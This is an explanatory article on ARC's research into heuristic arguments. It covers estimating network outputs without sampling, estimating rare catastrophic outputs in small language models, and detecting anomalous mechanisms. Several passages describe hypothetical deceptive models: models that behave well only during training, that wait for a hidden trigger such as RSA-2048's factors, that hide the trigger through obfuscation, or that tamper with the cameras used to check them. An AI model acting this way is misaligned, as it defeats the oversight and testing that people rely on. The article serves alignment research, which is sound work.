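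E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ different averages, and π is far too short to list them. Instead, π has to describe something about the network that helps estimate most of them. ARC cannot require accuracy for every context, because c might be a computer program that the network runs, and an estimator would then need to handle the worst possible program with no explanation of it.

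A simple example shows why such an estimator might exist. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs, where simple default assumptions predict 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling would take about 10,000 random runs. If the difference arises because different gates use the same input bits, an estimator given this explanation can calculate the correction without running the circuit.

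The difference might also be partly luck. Suppose only the first 10 bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 possible settings give 1. The explanation is then only that the other 90 bits make no difference. The estimator runs as many of the 1,024 cases as it has time for and counts each of the rest as one half. After 512 runs, if the outputs behave like coin flips, its expected squared error is about a quarter of sampling's. It cannot do much better, because there is nothing left to explain, so ARC asks only that an estimator match sampling in general. ARC expects much larger gains for networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

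ARC expects these explanations to be texts in a formal language, perhaps as long as the network's weights and just as unreadable. It thinks this length is enough because of the no-coincidence principle, by which an object with far more independent structure than its description can contain would be an outrageous coincidence.

The conjecture is very ambitious. Suppose the network's weights are empty and the context is a program that stops after a million steps. The conjecture then implies that a single estimator, given no explanations, approaches the average output of every such program as it gets more time. The estimator would have to search for each program's structure by itself. If the conjecture holds, one could also estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of their strategies, without having them play (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues,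 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*).

### Building the explanation during training

The principle is that a good explanation exists, but it doesn't include a way to find one. ARC therefore has a second version, "train and explain". A training algorithm T starts from a string of random bits, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training data, and produces θ. For every T, there must be an explaining algorithm E that produces π from the same random bits in at most a constant times T's running time. The error is now averaged over these random bits as well as over the context.

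E is meant to follow the training and record each piece of structure as T builds it into the weights. If E takes as long as T, producing and explaining a network takes twice as long as producing it alone. The original principle is the special case in which T and E both have unlimited time, so T can output the weights that are hardest to explain and E can output the most helpful explanation.

Tracking a network during training takes little compute, and it may also be necessary. Most cryptographers believe obfuscation can hide a program's structure completely. If it can do the same for a network's weights, no analysis of the finished weights could uncover the structure. An algorithm that tracked the training would have recorded that structure before anything hid it.

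In this version the estimator also doesn't have to verify the claims in the explanation. Suppose T tries many random sets of weights and keeps the one with the highest average output. That set is unusual only by luck, and no short argument about the weights would show how unusual it is. E has access to the search and can report it in the explanation. ARC estimates that verifying such reports would increase the estimator's running time by a factor equal to the length of θ, which it considers too much in practice.

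Nobody yet knows how to write these explanations. The leading idea at ARC is to describe a trained network as a typical random draw from some more structured distribution, which would amount to compressing the weights. Winer calls many of the ideas in this area half-baked and says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example. He would consider good toy examples a big success and says that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

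### Half-spaces and other random products

ARC began with problems in which everything is random, so no explanation is needed. In the first, each of k random vectors in n dimensions divides space into two half-spaces. The problem is to estimate the probability that a random point lies, for every vector, on the side the vector points towards.

The simplest guess is 2⁻ᵏ, which presumes that the k conditions are independent. They are not, because the vectors are rarely at exact right angles. For example, two vectors 60 degrees apart give a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/4. ARC's algorithm accounts for such relations by adding one half-space at a time:

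1. Start with the function that equals 1 everywhere.
2. Multiply it by the function that equals 1 on the right side of the next vector and 0 on the other side.
3. Replace the result with the closest polynomial of some low degree d, and return to step 2 until every vector has been used.
4. Calculate the exact average of the final polynomial.

If d = 0, the algorithm keeps only the average after each step and returns 2⁻ᵏ. If d = 1, it also tracks the direction of the surviving region. ARC sets d to the largest whole number for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε², the number of samples the opponent may use. In 100 dimensions, 10,000 samples give a degree of 2. Finding the closest polynomial in the obvious way would take time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is too slow, but a suitable choice of basis polynomials reduces this to nearly 1/ε².

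Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) extends the method to other products of simple random functions. After each multiplication, a program should keep the information about the product so far that most affects the final average. The remaining factors haven't been processed yet, but their distribution is known, so linear algebra can show which features matter most on average. Discarding the other features assumes that they will have little to do with the remaining factors.

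One application is estimating the number of solutions to a particular random formula with three variables per clause. ARC reports that its methods roughly match or outperform sampling for these formulas and for half-spaces, apart from logarithmic factors. They fall further behind sampling when estimating the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly 0 or 1.

If the entries are randomly −1 or +1 instead, doing as well as sampling is trivial. The permanent is then a sum of uncorrelated products, each equally likely to be −1 or +1. As with the Liouville function, one can evaluate some of the products and count the others as 0.

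These results are less settled than a published theorem. ARC has shared the details only as internal working notes and describes the post as an interim update.

### Wide random networks

Wu and colleagues published a more complete result for MLPs, with an algorithm, proofs, code and measurements. The algorithm takes the weights of one randomly drawn network and estimates the average of each output when the inputs follow a bell curve. It uses a version of cumulant propagation, which goes layer by layer without running the network on any input.

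If the algorithm tracks cumulants involving up to K neurons at a time, its mean squared error for a network of width n is at most of order 1/nᴷ. Raising K by one divides the error by about n and multiplies the work by about n. Sampling scales the same way, since n times as many runs also divide the squared error by n, but cumulants reach any given error with less computation.

Sampling needs time of order n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε², because each run takes about n² operations. Wu and colleagues prove that their basic algorithm needs no more than that, and that a faster version needs only n/ε². For a wide enough network, the faster version therefore beats sampling by a factor that grows with the width. The proof has several conditions:

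- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows.
- The function that each neuron applies is a polynomial, which ReLU is not. Wu and colleagues believe that they could extend the proof to general functions with more work.
- For the faster version, the target ε² has to be of order 1/n² or smaller.
- The error is an average over random weights, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any single network.

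A theorem establishes the heuristic estimator's accuracy within those limits. For random weights, the estimator loses little accuracy on average by ignoring the relations it hasn't calculated.

The 2022 version would not have been accurate enough. In a wide random network, the covariance of two different neurons is of order 1/√n, so dropping its higher powers becomes more accurate as the width n grows. The variance of a single neuron doesn't shrink, so the same approximation leaves an error that remains however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues therefore treat cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once separately and more exactly. For odd K, they also track one extra number, a sum over certain cumulants of the next order. When they removed these two changes as a test, the error stopped falling with width, as their theory predicted.

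The measurements use ReLU, with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. For the true averages, Wu and colleagues ran each network on 2³⁴ random inputs, about 17 billion. They counted arithmetic operations and compared the errors of both methods at equal cost. At width 256, the best versions of the algorithm did as follows:

| Hidden layers | Compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
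| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Results for two other common neuron functions were similar to those for ReLU.

The advantage over sampling grows for rare events. In one test, Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a check for whether its input exceeds 3, which makes the average output a probability. Their algorithm used about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. Its typical error was less than 30% even for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, for which a sample of 5,695 runs would almost always give an estimate of zero.

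Comparing the methods by number of operations favours the new one, however. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that its algorithms often run more slowly than sampling, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise them for real hardware. This may be fixable, since a small fraction of the operations takes up most of the running time.

### Deeper networks and a public contest

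Errors build up from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for L hidden layers of width n, the squared error relative to the variance is at most (L/n)ᴷ times a constant that depends on K. At K = 4, doubling the depth could then multiply this relative squared error by 16. To compensate, the width must grow along with the depth.

To find better methods, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) started a competition in May 2026 with AIcrowd, a platform that runs programming contests. Entrants submit a program that is given the weights of a random ReLU network and a fixed budget of operations, and must estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer. Any method is allowed, including sampling. ARC conceded in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its own methods break down as depth grows, but it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling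 entirely.

In the first scored phase, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best-performing methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that runs each network on a fixed, carefully spread set of input directions instead of random ones. It scored 4.2 times better than plain Monte Carlo sampling. Although the method involves no chance, it still seems to count as sampling under ARC's rule, because it uses the chosen directions to represent all the others.

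An account by another entrant, the security engineer jamesrahenry, suggests that the contest was closer than the ranking implies. He compared formulas with plain sampling at several network sizes and found that they performed almost equally well at width 256 with 32 layers. At width 64, sampling overtook the formulas at about 24 layers, but at width 1,024 it had not overtaken them by 48 layers. He also reports that one team replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with the true value, and that even this version would have finished only about fifth. His results are informal and nobody seems to have reviewed them. He finished 133rd of 311.

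The first phase is therefore evidence against the methods found so far, but it does not refute the principle that a good enough mechanistic algorithm exists. Failing to find one in a few weeks is weak evidence that there is none. The first phase does show that ARC's success at 4 layers does not carry over easily to 32.

For the second phase, which has a submission deadline of 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, explicitly to help methods based on cumulants. Because this change favours those methods, a win for them would be weak evidence that they work well on deep networks in general.

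### Trained, narrow and recurrent networks

ARC compares its programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would update the estimate after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder.

In a random network, the most important deviations from a bell curve involve only a few neurons at a time. Training can make particular relations among many neurons important, and an algorithm that only considers relations among up to K neurons would miss those involving more. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates become less reliable as the weights stop being random.

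ARC has made the most progress with trained weights on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained. The value that reaches the output neuron is then close to a polynomial in the inputs. ARC can write each cumulant of this value as an infinite sum calculated from the polynomial's coefficients. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the explanation π can hold all the coefficients the estimator needs, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them during training. By the end of 2025, ARC had found a fast enough way to compute the sum only when the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input.

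For narrow networks, adding more cumulants may not improve the estimate. The theorem lets the width grow as the target error shrinks. If the width stays fixed, at 4 for example, nobody knows how to match sampling for ever smaller errors, and in the measurements a higher K sometimes made the estimates for narrow networks worse. As a LessWrong commenter points out under ARC's 2025 post, many of the series involved are *asymptotic*. Their first terms improve the estimate, but the full series never converges.

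A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, feeding its output back in as input. In an ordinary random MLP, each layer has its own weights, so relations from earlier layers tend to fade. Shared weights can instead reinforce the same relation at every step. Recurrent networks can also carry out any computation, so a random one might contain a program with interesting behaviour. ARC has not matched sampling for random recurrent networks, but thinks that doing so could be a major step towards the full principle.

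Another gap is that all these results are for inputs from a known distribution, and nobody can write down the distribution of questions people ask a chatbot. Winer would accept using samples to learn about the data, because nothing has shaped the data to look good to people, whereas training shapes a model's weights that way, possibly deceptively. For example, a program might use samples to estimate the mean of a bell curve, then deduce the network's average output for inputs drawn from that curve. ARC has so far spent little time on the problem.

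### What a demand for proof costs

Other researchers have tried to prove facts about trained networks instead of estimating them. In "Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues looked for guaranteed lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 very small transformers, the kind of network used in language models. They trained each one to pick out the largest of a few numbers. Each had a single layer and fewer than 10,000 weights.

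There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the work grows exponentially with the length of the list. Gross and colleagues therefore used their understanding of how the networks find the largest number to write shorter proofs. They tried 102 proof strategies. The shorter proofs required more understanding of the network and usually gave weaker bounds. Trying every input showed an accuracy above 99%, while the shortest proofs gave lower bounds below 50%.

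They traced much of the loss to small, unstructured errors. A simplified description of a network never fits its weights perfectly, and what is left over looks random. Suppose 1,000 of these errors, each of size δ, feed into the same output. A proof that uses only their sizes must allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a total of 1,000δ. If their signs are random and independent, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 32δ. In a deeper network, each layer's bound builds on the worst-case total from the layer before, so the bounds quickly become useless.

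Later studies proved more about how networks calculate, but on networks of similar size. Wilson Wu, Gross and two colleagues, in "Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks" (2024), studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof method was about three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. In "Modular addition without black-boxes" (2024), Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied a ReLU layer in a network that adds numbers on a clock face. They showed that its neurons act like the rectangles in a numerical estimate of the area under a curve, which let them bound the layer's error without checking every input.

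ARC's method can handle a random network of 330,000 weights, the size of its 4-layer example, largely because presuming independence avoids adding up errors as if the worst case held. But the comparison with compact proofs favors ARC, because its networks are untrained and learned structure would make the presumption fail. A compact proof holds for the particular trained network it describes.

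## Rare failures and wrong reasons in trained AI models

ARC hopes that heuristic arguments will answer two questions about a trained model that ordinary testing can leave open. The first is how often the model would do something catastrophic that no test has caught it doing, a problem ARC calls *low probability estimation*. Researchers have tested methods for this on small language models, with mixed results. The second is whether an answer that looks good arose for the usual reason or only because the model found a way to fool the people checking it. ARC calls this problem *mechanistic anomaly detection* and does not yet have a working algorithm for it.

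### Three conditions, each one in a million

A sample will almost never include a very rare failure, but knowledge of a model's structure could help estimate how likely the failure is. In an example from ARC, a model fails only when three independent conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of failure is then 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one failure, which would take more than 30,000 years at a million runs a second. A tester who knows the three conditions can instead estimate the probability of each from about a million runs and multiply the results, which takes about three seconds in total.

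A million runs per condition gives only a rough answer, because each condition will occur about once and may not occur at all. A hundred million runs per condition would typically put each estimate within 10% of the true value and their product within about 17%, and would still take only five minutes.

The weak point is the multiplication, which relies on the presumption of independence. If the second condition held in 1% of the cases where the first did, the true probability would be 10⁻¹⁴, ten thousand times the estimate. These two conditions would occur together once in a hundred million runs, so three million runs would have about a 3% chance of showing them together. The tester would have to find the connection by examining how the model works.

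Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give several reasons to care about such small probabilities. Developers may run a model on far more inputs after release than during training, so a failure too rare to appear in training can still happen in use. The kinds of inputs can also change after release, and people who write "jailbreaks" look for inputs that make a model misbehave. In *deceptive alignment*, a particularly hard case, the model looks for clues about whether it is still in training and behaves well only while it is.

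To detect deceptive alignment, Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution that gives every possible real-world input at least a tiny probability. The estimator would then have to distinguish a tiny probability of catastrophe from zero. This works only if the definition of catastrophe is so strict that a well-behaved model could never meet it by accident.

### Rare words from small language models

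Wu and Hilton tested four estimation methods on three small language models, with one, two and four layers. Other researchers had trained the models on web text and computer code. Each model reads a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores each of 48,262 possible next tokens. Wu and Hilton always took the highest-scoring token as the output, and the rare event was that this token matched a chosen target.

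The inputs came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Python fragments ending in a colon, English words, Spanish word pieces, and capital letters after the words "He screamed". Nearly every token was drawn independently of the others, so the inputs looked more like shuffled word lists than sentences.

To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. They picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, in which even the most common target would appear less than once on average. The "true" values are rough for the rarest targets, because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

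Two of the methods use *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution where the target is more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose an input has three tokens, each equally likely to be any of 100, and only one of the million possible inputs produces the target. A sampler that picks the right token half the time in each position will hit that input once in eight tries on average. Each hit counts as 8 in a million, the input's original probability divided by its new one, so the average over all tries is the true probability of one in a million.

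Such a sampler is hard to find. One of Wu and Hilton's versions, ITGIS, uses the model's gradients, which measure how much each possible token would raise the target's score, to make helpful tokens more likely in each position separately. The other, MHIS, takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that help only in combination.

The method closest to a heuristic argument is called Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD):

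1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs. For each, record the 512 numbers from which the model calculates its final scores.
2. Choose a direction in this 512-dimensional space that matters especially for the target. Split each record into its part along that direction and the rest, in such a way that the two parts are uncorrelated.
3. *Assume* that the two parts are also independent. The first part of any record can then go with the second part of any other, which gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial records.
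4. Calculate the share of artificial records for which the target gets the highest score. Sorting the records first makes it unnecessary to go through all the pairs.

The gain depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the rare event. In Wu and Hilton's simplified case, a token with probability 10⁻⁹ requires about 32,000 runs if the two parts contribute equally, but a billion if one part contributes everything.

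QLD begins with a sample of the model's internal activity, so it is not purely deductive. The fourth method, GLD, is a simple baseline that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. Wu and Hilton also included the best constant guess, which represents how well plain sampling would do.

Their scoring rule gives 0 to an exact estimate. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4 and one ten times too low costs 6.7. Because the rule cannot handle an estimate of zero, they first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other targets. These are the average scores over the eight distributions, with lower scores better:

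| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS (importance sampling) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS (importance sampling) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

QLD did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. It came first in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, Spanish text on the one-layer model. Its lead over the constant guess also shrank from 0.80 with one layer to 0.46 with four. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more runs, it improved but then levelled off, still behind the importance sampling methods. They concluded that its main problem was a poor independence assumption, which more samples cannot fix.

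QLD used the same 65,536 runs for every target in a distribution, whereas importance sampling needed new runs for each target, or more than 16 million for 256 targets. The scores do not reflect this advantage.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling requires finding inputs that cause the rare event. If a model computed the SHA-256 hash of its input, no feasible search would find an input that gives a particular hash, but one could still get the probability by treating the output as random. Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe. With importance sampling, this amounts to *adversarial training*, the existing practice of finding bad inputs and training on them. An estimate that doesn't require finding bad inputs would offer a new way to train.

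### What followed the experiment

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and inputs. They objected to the adjustment made before scoring because that adjustment uses true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. They devised a score that accepts estimates of zero and applied it to the unadjusted results.

Importance sampling now looked much worse. For the rarest tokens, it often found no input that produced the target, so its estimate was zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. It was still the best of the older methods, so the adjustment was at least partly why it was outperformed in 2024.

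Parulekar and Liu also proposed a method called GA-AMLS. It starts with artificial records of the model's internal activity, drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones. It discards the records that are furthest from producing the target, copies the rest, changes the copies slightly without letting them get as far from the target as the discarded records, and repeats. If it keeps half the records each round, thirty rounds are enough to reach an event with a probability of about 10⁻⁹.

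When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, QLD did better because it tended to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophes might well prefer QLD for that reason.

This is progress in sampling more than in heuristic argument. GA-AMLS infers a probability from a sample of artificial records, which ARC's rule for mechanistic estimates forbids. It also makes its own independence assumption, treating the 512 coordinates of its fitted distribution as unrelated. Parulekar and Liu trace some of its worst underestimates to that distribution. Other recent work they describe also relies on importance sampling, to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question. ARC's success with rare events,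 described in the previous section, was on networks with random weights.

### Objections about rare events

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he came to doubt that its plan could work. He then published three essays on the obstacles with ARC's support, and ARC announced them on its website. In the essay *Low Probability Estimation* (Matolcsi, 2025), he calls the 2024 experiment a negative result for ARC's methods and raises several other objections.

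Matolcsi begins with a case much like ARC's three conditions. A model behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is 8 in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also be more likely to write untrue ones, and the model may contain no information about this correlation. ARC replies that an estimator only needs the information that the model has. If the weights encode the correlation, the explanation should include it, and otherwise nobody can expect a better estimate. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but he points out that it gives up an ordinary use of such estimates, which is to predict how often a model will misbehave, because a model usually has no information about how often users will provoke it.

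The Alignment Research Center (ARC) could still train against the estimate without treating it as a real-world probability. Matolcsi replies that someone would then have to construct realistic input distributions on which catastrophe is relatively likely, without being able to identify a single catastrophic input. If the estimate is unreliable, training could also lower it without reducing the danger. ARC agrees that the estimator must remain reliable under such training, and Winer's 2026 overview for ARC includes an "adversarially robust estimator" in the plan, but ARC does not have one for trained language models.

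A deceptive model could also misbehave only after receiving a signal that no test distribution is likely to contain. Christiano's old example is a model that behaves well until its input includes the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A random guess of the right length has a chance of about 10⁻³⁰⁸ of being one of the two factors. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of catastrophe would be roughly that small, and would hardly affect training. Yet the signal will be easy to send once computers can factor the number. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges the problem and expects to need a more sophisticated form of estimation, but has not proposed one.

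Matolcsi's greatest doubt is whether useful estimates are possible at all. He asks how likely ChatGPT is, given ten random words, to write at least 100 words that end in "I want to kill you". So many unlikely paths lead to that ending that he sees no way to add up their probabilities. ARC's usual answer is again that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's knowledge. Matolcsi says he tried for a year to understand what that means and still cannot explain it. If the model's knowledge means a probability that the model explicitly uses in its planning, he argues, ARC has to extract a belief from the model, which is the problem it started with.

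### The diamond in the vault

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the second use with the example of a model that predicts what several cameras will see over the next hour in a vault containing a diamond. The model may predict that the diamond will appear on camera because it will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. People who choose plans by their predicted results could then choose one that ends with good pictures and a stolen diamond. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the general risk of selecting actions for outcomes that merely look good.

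*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Matolcsi, 2025) describes ARC's proposed recipe for a model that guards the diamond:

1. Collect a large and varied set of cases in which the cameras show the diamond and nobody could have tampered with them.
2. Find an explanation of why the model's actions lead to those pictures. In every one of these cases, the explanation should involve the diamond actually staying in the vault.
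3. In each new case, compare the model's internal activity with the explanation.
4. Raise an alarm if they do not match. Either the cameras should not be expected to show the diamond, or they will show it for a different reason.

The recipe is attractive because nobody has to list the possible forms of tampering in advance. Filan introduced the idea in his 2023 interview with Mark Xu as a way to detect bad behaviour "without having to know exactly what it looks like".

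But every step after the first needs something that ARC does not have: a definition of an explanation, a way to decide when one applies to a single case, and a way to keep the number of partial explanations low enough to avoid constant false alarms. In 2026 Winer wrote of the method that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture", and that there is no serious evidence for it. He cannot begin to say how it would work, and he does not think anyone else at ARC can. He adds that many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the problem aside while it studies why models perform well. His outline of ARC's plan lists anomaly detection as optional.

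ARC has also considered an easier version, called *safe distillation*, with a clear definition of an anomaly. A trusted but slow model T and a faster, smarter model U solve the same problems, and an anomaly is any case where U's answer differs from the one T would give. The task is to notice these cases in about the time U takes, without running T. ARC thinks it must solve this version before it can solve the full problem. It hopes that the right parts of U contain enough information to predict T's answer.

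Matolcsi doubts that anyone could find those parts by matching U's reasoning to T's. Suppose U is a strong chess program and T searches every possible continuation of the game. They often choose the same move, but he cannot imagine which steps of T's search would correspond to which parts of U.

### Telling tampering from novelty

In the full problem, a new situation can be unusual without being bad. Matolcsi imagines that a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the model builds its own swarm to fight them off. The diamond is safe, but the alarm may go off because nothing like this happened in the cases the explanation was based on. He fears that even a new type of drill would cause a false alarm. His colleagues at ARC expected false alarms only in stranger situations, but agreed that they needed a way to tell harmless new situations from tampering.

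ARC's proposal relies on the fact that half-finished tampering gives inconsistent pictures. Suppose there are two cameras and the model carries out only part of its plan. If the plan is honest and the model skips locking the door, the robber takes the diamond and both cameras show an empty vault. If the plan is to tamper with both cameras and the model tampers with only one, one camera shows the diamond and the other does not. A plan is therefore suspicious if leaving out part of it would make the cameras show different things.

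Matolcsi considers this a clever idea but raises four objections:

- ARC has no method for deleting parts of a plan, and it is unclear why heuristic explanations would help. He suspects that ARC added the idea after realising that its original recipe would not work in new situations.
- A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion subsets. This worries him least, because an efficient search might avoid checking them all.
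- The model could hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. Leaving out the hiring would then simply prevent the tampering, with no inconsistent pictures. ARC's answer is to delete parts of the *explanation*, such as "the hired people will tamper with the second camera". Matolcsi does not see what this would mean in general. An honest plan also depends on gravity staying constant, and he has no idea what the pictures would look like without that.
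- The robber may be the one who tampers. An honest model that protects both cameras would then look guilty, because leaving out half of its defence would let the robber alter one of them. ARC accepts that this is a weakness and has no solution.

ARC also wanted to use anomaly detection to catch a deceptive model as it turns on its developers. Matolcsi objects that such a model may be acting for its usual reason, since both its good behavior in training and its later betrayal could be ways to gain power. With a definition of "usual reason" narrow enough to separate the two, the detector might raise an alarm whenever anything new happened. ARC believes there is a suitable definition between these extremes, but Matolcsi says he never understood why they think so.

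### What an explanation may take for granted

Both uses depend on finding explanations, and Matolcsi thinks ARC is most likely to fail here. Even in pure mathematics, he doubts ARC's assumption that every surprising truth has a fairly short explanation. He and his colleagues found no simple heuristic argument for the Hadamard conjecture, a statement about square tables of +1s and −1s that mathematicians overwhelmingly expect to be true. If ARC's assumption is right, the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

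Explaining language models involves a difficulty that mathematics lacks. A model given "Barack" will probably continue with "Obama". The reason lies in American history, not in the weights, so an explanation of the model has to accept the pairing as a brute fact, meaning one it does not explain. But if explanations may contain brute facts, one of them could be that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to. That explanation would fit all the tests without showing anything about whether the model is deceptive.

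When Matolcsi was at ARC, the plan was to use a scoring rule that rewarded explanations for covering what matters most within a limited computing budget, instead of drawing a fixed line. He saw no way to write such a rule. Suppose a model encodes the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but no theory that connects them. A search for the best explanation might use its whole budget rediscovering gravity, which isn't in the model, and never reach the part of the model that plans to deceive.

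In 2025, an ARC researcher replied that these brute facts were among the objections that worried him most, along with false alarms and the RSA-2048 problem. After further discussion, he conceded that ARC could not avoid the issue in any realistic application. In 2026, a researcher who had recently returned to ARC wrote that ARC now had much clearer answers to most of the questions about finding explanations. He did not know whether Matolcsi would find these answers more comforting, but he called them bolder and easier to refute.

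The main change is that ARC now expects to explain everything about a pure computation. It was once willing to let an explanation accept as a brute fact that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Now it wants to estimate from a chess program's internals how much losing the queen reduces the program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out a set of games. Under the matching sampling principle, ARC can no longer excuse a failure by calling the behaviour a brute fact.

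ARC would keep brute facts only for data from the outside world, and wants them to be as simple as possible. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, but the claim "this model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should not select it. ARC also no longer plans to divide a budget among questions, because a single explanation built during training should help with any typical question about the model. The estimator would use its own computing time to handle details that have no structure.

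Matolcsi also asked how an explanation could cover things outside the model, such as a Python interpreter, the internet or the people it talks to. The 2026 reply is that the explanation should include facts about them, for example that a calculator returns correct answers. ARC would learn these facts from data and try to cover roughly the ones the model has learned. According to the reply, ARC still has to decide which outside facts to include.

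A related worry is about explanations that rely on someone's goals. People expect food in a shop because its staff are competent and stocking the shelves is their job, without knowing how the food gets there. This kind of explanation is useless for the vault, because "the AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is good at its job" fits honest protection and tampering equally well. The same problem arises if the model hands the task to another AI. The 2026 reply agrees with Matolcsi on this point. ARC's methods would not guarantee that an aligned model builds only aligned successors, and ARC would offer that model the same help with alignment that it offers human researchers.

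These replies settle where ARC would draw the line, but they also mean that ARC has to explain much more. Nobody has tested these ideas on a network that does anything complicated. The researcher suggests trying to account for outside data only after ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings. Matolcsi thanked the researcher and said that he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond.

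Matolcsi puts the chance that the full plan will succeed at about zero. He reports that his colleagues usually said 10–20%, and Christiano's figure in 2026 was about 10%. They therefore disagree mostly about whether a plan with so little chance of success is worth pursuing. Matolcsi thinks the research may well produce a useful technique even if the plan fails.

### Hidden structure and the case for watching training

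Even if every behaviour of a network has an explanation, obfuscation could make that explanation impossible to find in the finished weights. Strictly, the guarantee most cryptographers believe possible is that nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can tell from an obfuscated program which of two equally long programs with the same behaviour was the original.

Suppose one version of a model always behaves well, and another behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. In ordinary code, an inspector could find the part that multiplies two numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048. If the code were obfuscated, reading it would not show which version it was. Testing would not help either, since the inspector does not know the factors. The inspector also could not use the presumption of independence to estimate the chance of bad behavior, because that calculation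 requires seeing the check.

Nobody has shown that ordinary training hides structure this thoroughly. But ARC wants a method that works even in the worst case, and Winer calls the usual analysis of finished weights hopeless if the weights could be obfuscated this way.

This is why ARC wants to build its explanation during training, before anything can hide the structure. Whenever the model learned a fact, the explanation would gain it too. Winer gives the example of a chemical that improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer. If the model learned this but its developers did not know it, an estimator using the explanation could still flag a plan to use the chemical as dangerous. Some people have asked whether ARC would in effect be training a second model that it knows to be honest, and Winer considers this loosely correct.

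The record of training may also have a compact form. AlphaZero became very strong at chess and Go by playing against itself, without examples of human games, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers it used determine all of its weights. Together they are a complete and very short description of the network, but reproducing the network from them means repeating the whole training. Winer suggests that a good explanation might add a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster at reproducing the network. He suspects a connection between such descriptions and a record of training, but says that ARC does not fully understand it.

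To follow a language model's training, ARC would have to start at the beginning, when the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. The model learns particular tasks only later, so ARC would have to explain why it predicts text well in a form general enough to turn later into an explanation of any specific behaviour. Matolcsi finds this daunting. He also notes that a company might keep building on a base model it trained in 2024, when nobody was recording the training. He believes ARC thinks this could make the plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

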